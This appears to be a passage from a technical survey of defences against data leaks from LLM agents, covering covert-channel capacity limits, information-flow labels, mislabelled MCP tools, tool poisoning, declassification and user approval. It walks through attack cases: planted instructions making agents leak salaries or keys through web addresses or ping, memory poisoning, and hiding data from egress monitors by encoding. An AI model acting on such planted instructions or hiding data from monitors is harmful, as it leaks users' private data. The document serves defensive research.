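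When labels are missing, a tool can try to reconstruct afterwards where data came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches records of an agent's past work for similarities in wording and meaning between what the agent read and what it sent. On its developers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The higher score doesn't make it a better defence against encoding, because it works after the event and its search for copied content relies on similarity, which a good encoding removes. FIDES assumes that anything the model writes may depend on everything it has read, which probably lowers its score on a test of exactly which data went where.

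### Limiting what a message can carry

Another approach is to reduce the room for hidden data in every message, without trying to work out which messages contain any. If a text has n places where the writer can choose among k equivalent forms, those choices can carry up to

n log₂ k bits.

If an agent's output has forty places that can each be written in two ways, the choices can hide 40 bits, enough for a 12-digit number. Software that converts every place to one standard form removes those choices, so those places can no longer carry hidden data.

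The most complete version of this idea comes from Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. The May 2026 paper describes software that processes an agent's outgoing text, images and audio in four main ways:

- It normalises text by removing invisible characters and converting equivalent forms to a standard one. Stricter settings also standardise wording and grammar, or have a language model rewrite the message.
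- It re-encodes media. For pictures, it rounds each colour value by at most 2 units on a scale from 0 to 255, which erases very small differences. Larger ones survive, and erasing those too would start to damage the picture visibly.
- It asks for proof of origin. Trusted programs, such as a chart generator, attach a cryptographic signature to the files they make. Signed files of an approved type go out unchanged, and the software re-encodes everything else. Metere chose signatures because no classifier can reliably tell a genuine recording from data converted into sound. An attacker who controls a signing program can still get any file approved.
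- It keeps a capacity budget for each destination. Each suspicious message uses up some of the budget, according to how many hidden bits the software estimates it could carry. When the budget runs out, the software delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

The budget holds at most B bits and refills at r bits per hour, so a destination can receive at most B + rT hidden bits over T hours. With made-up values of B = 64 and r = 8, the limit for a day is 64 + 8 × 24 = 256 bits. That is too small for a customer database but enough for a strong encryption key. The limit also holds only if the software never underestimates how much a message carries. Metere's estimates are deliberately high for random-looking strings, so harmless attachments can use up the budget, but the estimates might be too low for data hidden in natural wording.

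Unlike NIMBUS, this budget doesn't require knowing what the secret is. It is also tracked per destination, so starting a new conversation shouldn't reset it.

Metere doubts that labels could catch encoded or hidden data, because a model transforms data in ways that no tracking software can follow. This is a fair objection to tracking individual values through a model, but FIDES doesn't try to track them that way.

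### Measuring residual capacity

To measure what gets past the defence, Metere hides a random bit X in a message, runs the message through the software, and has a decoder produce a guess Y. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], summed over all values of x and y.

The mutual information between the hidden bit and the decoder's guess is 1 bit if the decoder is always right and 0 if its guess is independent of the hidden bit. A decoder that is right 75% of the time for both values recovers about 0.19 bits. Accuracy alone can mislead in a small test. A decoder that always answers "0" might be right 54 times in 100, and a formula based on accuracy would then give a small positive leakage, even though the mutual information is zero because the answer never changes.

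Metere tested fifteen encoders. With every stage of the software switched on, residual capacity fell to zero for the fourteen whose hiding place the software could destroy. The fifteenth used a visible property of the whole picture. Forcing that property to the same value in every picture would make the pictures useless, so the software rounds it to one of eight levels, which limits the encoder to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per picture.

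The default settings are much weaker. They make only changes that no reader would notice and block obvious credentials. The other stages only log what they would have done. On average, the default settings removed 60.2% of the capacity of the text channels. Four of the text encoders still got their whole message through, although the software flagged them every time.

Metere is the paper's only author, works for the company that sells the software, and built both the defence and the attacks. The encoders hid data in the kinds of variation that the software was designed to remove, so the zeros mainly confirm that it does so. They also apply only to the decoders in the test. If M is the message that leaves the software, the decoder works from M alone, and therefore

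I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M).

A better decoder might recover information from a message that this decoder could not read. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always convey one bit through its actions, by either sending a message or staying silent.

### An independent test of rewriting

Dimgba and Williams tested rewriting separately from Metere's product. They used two open models to write replies, hid short messages in them, and had another model reword the replies while keeping their meaning. Some of the hidden messages were in words substituted after the reply was written, and others were in choices made while the model was generating it. The main comparison covers 104 replies, each with a clean version:

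| When the software rewrote a reply | Messages in substituted words destroyed | Messages hidden during generation destroyed | Clean replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flagged it | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| When a strict detector flagged it | 1 | 51 | 1 |

Rewriting replies worked well, but when a detector chose which replies to rewrite, the defence again depended on recognizing hidden messages. The strict detector flagged one reply with substituted words and one clean reply, so at that threshold it was no better than chance. A fixed rule removed all 104 messages written in invisible characters.

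In a smaller test with 48 replies, an attacker who switched hiding methods after a failure recovered 19 bits per round by the end, compared with 10 for an attacker who never switched. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The substituted words carried only one to four bits per reply, so an attacker would need many replies to extract a password. Dimgba and Williams caution that failing to recover a whole message doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

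These results favour rewriting every message to an outsider, but a reworded contract or program may no longer be correct. The study checked its rewrites only with automatic similarity scores, which don't show whether facts or code are still right. Metere adds that a rewriting model takes time and money to run and might itself follow instructions planted in the text.

### Restricting web addresses

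Web addresses are easier to restrict than prose because they don't need to be freely worded. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule in ChatGPT that lets the agent load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. An address that someone has just made to carry an encoded salary would almost certainly fail this test, and the software wouldn't need to decode it.

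OpenAI prefers this to a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere. The guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address itself, so the page could still contain harmful instructions. The agent still chooses which known address to load, and this choice can carry small amounts of information, as a security researcher points out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

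## What happens when tools, data sources or policies are labelled wrongly?

Encoding a salary list doesn't remove its label, but that only helps if the label was right. The software that checks an outgoing message compares labels, not contents. If a label is wrong, the software can apply its rule correctly and still let data leak.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, studied rule-following and labelling separately. They built a gate that decides which of a clinic's documents an AI assistant may fetch for the person using it. The gate looks up the person's role, the patients assigned to them and the document's label, but never reads the request or the document. The researchers labelled 105 synthetic documents by hand and checked the gate's decision on each document for each of 24 people, from doctors to IT contractors. All 2,520 decisions matched the written policy,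 as they should with a fixed rule. When language models wrote the labels instead, the same gate made wrong decisions with every model tested.

### False labels on data

If the salary list that only the user and HR may read is wrongly labelled public, the permitted-flow check accepts any recipient. This can happen without anyone deciding to make the list public. In Microsoft's format for labelling tool calls, a field with no label of its own takes the label of the structure around it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a chat message call is public as a whole, but its text has a list of two permitted readers. If a developer forgot to label the text, it would become public too.

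Integrity labels go wrong most easily when a trusted source contains text written by outsiders. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the tools that agents use to read code repositories. Those tools label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. This is a reasonable guess about who can write to each repository, but if a company's help desk copies customer complaints into a private repository, an outsider can hide an instruction in a complaint and the agent will read it as trusted text.

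The damage from one false label depends on how the policy combines the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules. In this table, the stranger has planted an instruction for the agent to send him the salary list.

| False label | If satisfying either rule is enough | If the call must satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| None | blocked | blocked |
| Salary list marked public | sent | blocked |
| Stranger's text marked trusted | sent | blocked |
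| Both of these | sent | sent |

Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a post if either the integrity check or the confidentiality check passes, so wrongly labelling data as trusted also disables the confidentiality check. Requiring both checks to pass gives some protection against a single labelling error. It gives none if the confidentiality label is wrong and the planner makes a mistake without being manipulated, because only that label can stop such a mistake.

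### Labels that go out of date

A label can be right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Suppose the user asks the agent to post the Project X summary in a team channel instead of emailing it. The user, the colleague and the manager may all read the summary, and on Monday they are the channel's only members. On Tuesday a contractor joins. Microsoft's policy handles this by fetching the current members when the agent tries to post from an untrusted context. It then removes everyone who may read the text:

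{user, colleague, manager, contractor} − {user, colleague, manager} = {contractor}.

Someone in the channel isn't allowed to read the summary, so the software asks the user before posting. With Monday's member list, the software would find no such person and would post the summary to the contractor without asking. Even a current list omits people who join later and read the channel's history.

Labels can also disappear when an agent saves data for later. Suppose the agent reads the salary list on Monday and writes a note about it to memory. If the memory keeps only the text, the software has no record on Tuesday of where the note came from. It might load the note as trusted and public, along with the user's own preferences, and the agent could then email the salaries to anyone.

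Untrusted text can come to be treated as trusted in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let a malicious document or website plant instructions in the app's memory feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed an agent that keeps labels with stored data. In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. For each stored result, SPA keeps the value, the label and a description. The planner sees only the description, which is enough to write a plan that uses the invoice. The software checks this plan using Monday's label before any tool runs, just as it would for a newly fetched invoice.

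On a version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on earlier ones, a standard attack against SPA succeeded in 0.2% of cases with label checks on. The agent retrieved the stored result it needed in 89.9% of cases with the checks and 95.4% without them. But the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside data to make consequential decisions.

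Girrens and Wang assume that the deployer's labels, policies and links between tool names and programs are correct, so their test doesn't measure the effect of false labels. A saved label can also become outdated. If HR withdraws a colleague's access to a document on Tuesday, a label saved on Monday will still list her as a reader.

### Tools that do more than they declare

Tools need labels too, because the software has to know which ones can send data out. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to offer tools to models. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, and MCP's maintainers reviewed these hints in a March 2026 post. The server uses them to declare whether the tool changes nothing (the read-only hint), whether it deals with outside parties (the open-world hint), whether its changes are destructive, and whether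 repeating a call is safe.

Microsoft suggests these rules as a way to add information-flow control without writing a policy for every tool:

| What the server declares | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Read-only, no outside parties | always allows the call |
| Read-only, outside parties | allows the call if all its arguments are public |
| Destructive | may ask the user |

The first rule makes a false hint dangerous. Suppose the agent has a tool for previewing web links, whose server declares that the tool is read-only and involves no outside parties. The stranger's email tells the agent to preview an address that ends in the salary figures. The software allows the call without checking any labels, and the stranger's server receives the figures as part of the address.

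The read-only hint was true in this case, because fetching a page changes nothing, but a read-only tool can still leak data. The other hint was false, though an honest developer could easily make the same mistake. The MCP maintainers note that "external" could mean anything outside the company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

A similar error led to a real vulnerability in Claude Code. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the software asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and then `ping` a domain name that contained them. Looking up that name would send the keys to the attacker.

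Tools can also read or write more than their descriptions cover. Suppose an email search tool follows links in emails and adds text from the linked files to its results. If the developer wrote its labelling function only for emails, the salary list could arrive with the label of an email that links to it. A check based on that email's recipients might then let the salaries go to the manager in the Project X summary. A summarising tool might save a copy of every email on its vendor's server, where no label check applies.

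*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers mismatches between a tool's description and its code, including undeclared side effects and functions that a tool claims but doesn't have. They can arise without an attacker, for example when a developer changes the code but not the description. An earlier study cited in the paper looked for misleading descriptions across 10,240 servers. Not all such mismatches are security problems, so even a precise count would not give the share of tools with a false label.

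The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. The protocol left that decision to each client. The maintainers write that, in practice, most clients treat a server as trusted if the user installed it.

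### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Besides giving false hints, the owner of a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the planner reads when it chooses a tool. This attack is called tool poisoning. Trail of Bits pointed out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that it can work before the agent has used any of the server's tools.

In the Project X example, the calendar tool's description might contain an instruction for the planner to copy every email to an outside address. If the software labels tool descriptions as trusted, the resulting call meets the trusted action requirement, and the outsider receives the summary unless the policy also requires permitted flow.

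SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner. The software first uses only the user's request to work out what abilities the task needs, such as "search mail" and "send a message". The planner writes its plan in terms of those abilities, and a later step matches them to installed tools. This keeps a poisoned description from influencing the plan, but the matching often fails. Girrens and Wang found that these failures limited the agent in this mode more than the label checks did.

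### Labels written by models

Developers can write labels by hand, but it takes work. To add a server to Microsoft's gateway, which attaches labels to ordinary MCP tools, a developer must specify the structure of each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy. Access-control systems can supply some labels automatically, such as an email's recipients or a repository's visibility. For everything else, developers could save work by having a language model read each document or tool description and write the label.

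Thornton and colleagues tested this shortcut with six models in seven configurations. The models put 78% to 86% of documents in the right sensitivity category, such as clinical or financial. They did much worse at listing the roles allowed to read each document, and one configuration got that list right only 23% of the time. The difference makes sense, because a document's text shows that it contains a diagnosis but not whether the clinic lets nurses read it.

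The labels were also unstable. When each configuration labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. This doesn't depend on whether the researchers' own labels were right. Larger models, more reasoning and majority voting didn't solve the problem.

A further test used 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. The best configuration judged 87.8% correctly but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that got all 20 wrong and everything else right would score 90.7%.

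*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports much better results for labelling tools. That 2026 study had people and OpenAI's o1 model independently label the tools in a benchmark on five security attributes, then measured their agreement with Cohen's κ. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two labellers agreed 95% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, κ would be 0.9. In the study it was 0.9456 overall.

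That result offers limited reassurance because the people and the model both worked from descriptions of the tools, not the tools' behaviour, so a false description could mislead them all in the same way. The model also rated a web-navigation tool, which matters for leaks, as low sensitivity, while the people rated it as moderate. The study recommends that people review the model's labels, which could catch an error like this one.

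There is no comparable error rate for labels written by people. Thornton and colleagues treated their handwritten labels as correct by definition, and no published study seems to measure how often developers or administrators mislabel data in deployed agents.

When a model assigns the labels, attackers can try to influence its choices. For example, a stranger can try to word an email so that the model labels it trustworthy. If this works, the software will treat the email as trustworthy even when it enforces its rules correctly.

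### Estimating which inputs mattered

Models can also introduce errors after labelling, when software tries to drop the labels of inputs that didn't affect an output. In this approach, called permissive propagation, it is hard to tell which inputs those were.

Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a project by Storek, Holzer and colleagues, measures how much a model's output would respond to small changes in a given part of the input. This gives an upper limit on the information that such changes could carry into the output, and the researchers have a computer-checked proof of the limit. They report that GIF detects nearly all the relevant flows on benchmarks for prompt injection and privacy leaks. In the system described in *GIF* (2026), simple heuristics assign the original labels, and a language model uses the GIF scores as evidence when deciding whether to allow an action. The proof covers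 only the flow measurement, so it does not guarantee that the labels or the final decision are correct.

The proof also covers only small changes, and measuring only those can make an important input look irrelevant. *Sightline* shows that measures of this kind contain a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to its output. Suppose the agent asks a model whether a salary is above £50,000, and the model answers "yes" with p = 0.999. The factor is then 0.001, so the measured influence of the salary is close to zero, although the answer depends entirely on it. Confident answers are common, with p above 0.99 for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

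Sightline instead measures how much attention the model gives each input, and a trained classifier decides which inputs the model used. The classifier can miss real flows, so the developer sets a limit on the miss rate in advance. With the limit at 1%, it missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary ones, depending on the model. The limit holds only on average, and only if the calls in use resemble those in the calibration data. An attacker who writes unusual text to make the classifier overlook it would break that assumption.

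Small misses can also add up. If a label has to survive five model calls, and each has an independent 1% chance of dropping it, the chance of losing it is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Once the label is gone, the policy check can't restore it.

### Who writes the policy

A policy can be wrong even if every label is right. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can do this in advance for an agent, because its task exists only once the user types a request. The narrowest useful policy for the Project X request, which nobody could have written before the user asked, would let the agent read mail about the project, send one message to the manager and do nothing else.

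Follow-up requests make this harder. If the user says "send it to the finance team too", the software has to widen the policy. It could clear the conversation and work out a new policy from the user's words alone, but the agent would lose what it had done so far. If the software keeps the conversation, the stranger's email is still in it when a model decides what the new policy should allow. Christodorescu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

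Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by applying one general rule, such as permitted flow, to every tool. CaMeL instead lets them write a separate policy for each tool, which allows finer distinctions. But Girrens and Wang note that its protection then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

In Microsoft's design, a tool server can also send a policy with each tool's description. This is convenient when the server belongs to the same company as the client, since its developers know what the tool does. But if an outsider runs the server, the outsider writes the rule meant to restrict their own tool, so the client needs a stricter rule of its own.

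*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that any system that generates policies should also verify them formally. Verification can prove that a policy enforces a stated constraint, but the paper acknowledges that showing the constraint matches what the user wanted is still an unsolved problem. The test by Thornton and colleagues comes closest to measuring an error rate for policies written by models, because the list of permitted readers is part of the policy that the gate enforces.

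### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, the extension to CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, can find some violations before the agent calls any tool. Its rules are formulas about all the paths a plan might take. For example,

AG(call_send_email → recipient_trusted)

means that in every state on every path (AG), if the agent is sending an email, the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. Rules can also concern order, such as not sending anything until the user has approved it.

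The rule about recipients depends on which sources are trusted. CaMeLoT ranks sources from most to least trusted: trusted values, the user's input, outside tool results, and the output of the quarantined model. It gives each derived value the rank of its least trusted source. The developer sets these ranks in the configuration. Suppose the configuration treats the company directory as trusted, but guests can edit their own entries. A guest could list himself under the manager's name, and the checker would approve a plan that sends the summary to his address instead of the manager's, with a valid proof that the plan follows the rule.

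The formulas themselves are easy to get wrong. A developer might write the rule about approval as

A[¬call_send_email U call_ask_user],

meaning that on every path the agent sends no email until it asks the user. In the standard definition of "until" (U), the second event has to happen eventually. The rule would therefore reject a harmless plan that sends no email and never asks. It would also say nothing about calendar invitations, which can carry the same text to the same people.

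CaMeLoT can have a language model draft rules from the user's request. The model has to choose from a fixed set of requirement types, and ordinary software rejects drafts that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. These checks can't detect a valid rule that expresses the wrong requirement. For example, if the user says "don't share this with anyone before I've seen it", the checks would accept a rule that covers only `send_email`.

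CaMeL still does the checks that depend on actual values or lists of readers while the plan runs. Neither stage would therefore catch a false reader list.

### How to catch or limit wrong labels

The simplest protection is to assume the worst when a label is missing. The MCP defaults assume that a tool without hints may make changes, including destructive ones, and may deal with outside parties. Microsoft suggests similar defaults for data. The software can assume that everything in a tool call may appear in the result, mark results from open-world tools as untrusted, and mark results from tools that require a login as private. If the link-preview tool had lacked hints, the software would not have allowed the call automatically. But many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Defaults also don't protect against false labels.

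Reviewers can catch false declarations by comparing them with what the tool does. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that a registry of approved servers inspect each tool's source code and confirm, for example, that a tool declared closed makes no outside network calls. Language models can help with such reviews, but *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* found that they rely too heavily on the description when asked to confirm that it matches the code, and give too much weight to suspicious details when asked to find a mismatch. Running the tool in isolation and recording its traffic gives more direct evidence, though it can miss behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

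A developer can also enforce a tool's declaration. The MCP maintainers recommend network controls or isolation wherever a guarantee is needed. If a firewall lets the link-preview tool reach only company servers, the tool can't send data to the stranger's server, however the tool is labelled.

Inspection results go out of date when a tool changes, and MCP allows a server to change its list of tools over time. A digital signature on a tool's description shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, so the software can refuse any version that the developer hasn't reviewed. The signature doesn't show that the description is true, and it doesn't stop the server from changing the code behind the description. The reviewer would also need a signature on the code and a way to confirm that the server is running that code.

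The best source for confidentiality labels is usually the permissions that already control access to the data. If the software checks them when the agent reads a file and again when the agent sends a message, it doesn't have to rely on a model's guesses or an outdated list. Wrong permissions still lead to wrong labels. If someone has opened the salary folder to the whole company, the agent may send the salary list to any employee. That employee could already have opened the folder, but the agent might show the list to someone who would never have looked.

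Permissions are less useful for integrity labels, because they show who can read a document more reliably than who wrote each part of it. A help-desk ticket can have a trustworthy owner and still contain text written by a stranger. To label it correctly, the software would need to record who wrote each field or comment and treat text of unknown origin as untrusted.

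## Who decides when protected data may be released?

Even when every label is correct, an agent sometimes has to send data to someone the data's label excludes. Suppose a patient asks her agent to send a doctor's letter to her health insurer to support a claim. The letter's label allows only her and the doctor to read it, so the permitted-flow check blocks the call. It would also block a summary of the letter. The Project X summary for the manager has the same problem.

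Declassification is a deliberate exception to a confidentiality label that lets protected data flow to readers the label excludes. Endorsement is the matching exception for integrity, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. For example, a user might endorse a supplier's invoice so that the agent can pay it.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, draws on older research that classifies release policies by what information may be released, who may release it, where in the system, and when. For example, a narrow exception for a doctor's letter would allow only that letter to be sent, with the patient's authorization, through the insurer's claims portal, after she has opened a claim.

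### Keeping outsiders out of the decision

Robust declassification permits a release only if the decision to release the data came from a trusted context. The agent may send the letter to the insurer if the patient named both in her request. If the agent has just read a stranger's email giving a "new address for claims", the context is untrusted and the software blocks the release.

Costa and colleagues point out that checking for trusted action but not for permitted flow amounts to a form of this. The either-or rule that Kolluri and colleagues use for outbound tools has the same effect. Both keep outsiders from triggering a release, but they don't catch the planner's mistakes, as the salary-list example showed.

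Endorsement needs similar protection, or an attacker could use one exception to create others. In LLMbda, the `endorse` operation can't make a value more trusted than the context in which it runs. If an attacker's text produces a program containing `endorse`, that program runs as untrusted and the operation has no effect. The attacker can get around this only if an earlier step endorsed their text, because a program built from it would then run as trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse marked values again. They haven't yet formally worked out what this guarantees.

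### Fixed rules

A developer can write some exceptions in advance and let ordinary software apply them. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can work for text that outsiders may have written. A model proposes a value, such as a file path or a time interval. Trusted code converts it to a standard form, checks it against trusted records and releases it for one field only. Free text never qualifies for release, so when the agent copies an email into a field meant for evidence, the text stays untrusted there.

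The same approach suits confidential data with a simple structure. If a client asks when the user is free on Friday, a model can propose "14:00 to 15:00", and trusted code can check the proposal against the calendar and release only those two times. The titles of the user's other meetings then stay private, even if the model includes them in its proposal.

A fixed rule can also limit a release to one exact message. In *Agent libOS*, each permission to release data can be used only once and covers one sender, one recipient, one payload and particular versions of the source data. Permission to send Monday's letter therefore doesn't cover a version the doctor revised on Tuesday. No rule in the agent's software can control what the insurer does with the letter afterwards.

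Anthropic designed Claude Code's monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A trained model still decides whether an action falls under this prohibition, so the monitor can miss a case.

Fixed rules work less well for documents. A rule that lets the insurer receive doctors' letters would also let through a letter that mentions a relative's illness, because the software checks the document's type but not its contents.

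### Answers that can carry only a few bits

FIDES can use free text without releasing it, by having a quarantined model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues add that form, or type, to the label and order types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted public page gets the label ((U, L), bool). A policy can then allow a consequential action to use this answer while rejecting a string from the same page.

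An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. If the quarantined model must choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email, its answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. This number limits how much a stranger's text can influence the planner when the software endorses the answer, and how much of a secret can get out when the software declassifies it.

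These limits apply to single answers, but an agent can ask many questions. A hundred yes-or-no answers can carry 100 bits, enough to reveal a random 15-character password. A salary in whole pounds below £131,072 (2¹⁷) takes only 17 questions, because each one can halve the remaining range, starting with "Is it above £65,535?"

The type labels in FIDES don't count answers. Joining bool with bool gives bool, so a context that contains a hundred answers has the same label as a context that contains one. The software would need a separate limit B for the whole task:

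Σ log₂ nᵢ ≤ B,

where nᵢ is the number of options for answer i. With B = 8, the agent could use eight yes-or-no answers or five three-way choices. If the same secret comes up in several tasks, the limit has to follow the secret, or an attacker could collect a few bits each day.

Even a one-bit answer can do a lot of harm, because it can reveal a whole secret, such as whether Dana's name is on the redundancy list. A developer therefore has to approve the question as well as the size of the answer.

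Garby and colleagues make a related criticism of FIDES. When a policy lets a small answer through, a reviewer of that run can't tell whether it was the intended exception or a leak. LLMbda makes each endorsement an explicit step in the program, so a reviewer can find it. In their example, the agent sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program has to fix the list of categories, because an attacker who could add to it could choose the subject line. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ n limit for this construction to future work.

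Many useful exceptions can't be covered by a short list. To pay a bill, for example, an agent needs an account number, which could be almost anything. Garby and colleagues let their banking agent endorse such values, provided the planner writes the endorsement into its plan before the agent reads any outside data. With one model, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it. With another model, it completed 31 and 26. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the differences may be due to chance, but some tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, which the checks block without endorsement.

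Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs when endorsement was available. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement records a trust decision the user made by giving the agent that task. The user may not have realised how much that decision covered.

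### Asking a person

An agent can ask the user to approve each call or to endorse the data once. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless but untrusted email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the list without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and it must ask for approval ten times. If the user endorses the email before the agent reads it, one decision covers all ten calls.

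Their agent chooses between the two. If no consequential call will follow, the agent can read the data without asking for endorsement, because asking would only waste the user's time. Endorsement is convenient, but if a stranger has added an eleventh item to the list, the user has to notice it when endorsing the list, because the agent won't ask again before carrying it out.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a matching one-time decision for confidentiality. They reason that the user should approve each call because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. If a user declassified her whole mailbox to release the Project X summary, she would also remove the label that keeps the rest of her mail private.

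Asking about every call works only if people read the questions. People may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue." Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative.

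Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Plans may need changes more often, but the difference is also consistent with people paying more attention to fewer, larger decisions.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Similarly, a user asked to approve "Send `#query_llm_0` to the manager?" can't make an informed decision without seeing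 the text that `#query_llm_0` stands for.

Letting users write standing rules doesn't solve the problem either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed every action themselves, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer.

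The rules failed mainly because people put off the decision. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", and a person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The study covered spending and deletion as well as leaks, and Yan compares the three designs only as wholes because they differed in several ways. Still, people evidently found it hard to decide about a whole category before seeing a particular case.

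Software shouldn't try to infer a release rule from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a lasting preference. Refusals can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Information-flow control handles this case well because refusing a release leaves the data's label unchanged, so the software also checks the agent's next attempt, whichever tool it uses.

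### Letting a model decide

A model can read every message without tiring, but it makes mistakes. It is more reliable at judging whether a message reveals a particular fact, which mostly takes reading comprehension, than at judging whether the recipient ought to have that fact, which depends on social norms.

Models come close to people at recognizing when a message leaks protected information. Guo and colleagues' grading model agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 protected facts, partly because it had a written statement of what was protected. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, the grading model agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time and may have missed about 10% of the subtler cases. People agreed with one another only 84% to 86% of the time. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), graders had the harder task of judging how much detail a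 message disclosed. One grading model agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time and another 82.1%, and the annotators also differed among themselves. Nobody was trying to deceive these graders, so the figures are optimistic for a model that guards real releases.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) argues that current models can't yet reliably judge on their own what is appropriate to disclose. Its researchers used GPT-5.5 to recreate the labels for an existing benchmark. In one case, the labels marked an applicant's therapy attendance and anxiety scores as necessary to share when explaining uneven grades to a university admissions committee. In a health-privacy test by Thornton and colleagues, the best configuration also allowed more than half of the unlawful disclosures.

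These errors matter less if the model can't grant permission. In *Agent libOS*, a classifier's verdict can block a release or send it to a person, but can't authorise one. A mistaken "no" therefore causes a delay or an extra question, while a rule or a person still has to agree before a mistaken "yes" can lead to a release. But FLOWSEAL's release check can let a message through on its own, so a mistaken "yes" there leaks data.

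### Context that labels leave out

The case for using judgement rather than fixed labels rests largely on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises it, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A flow can break those norms if it involves the wrong actor, recipient or type of information, or if it violates the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or with consent.

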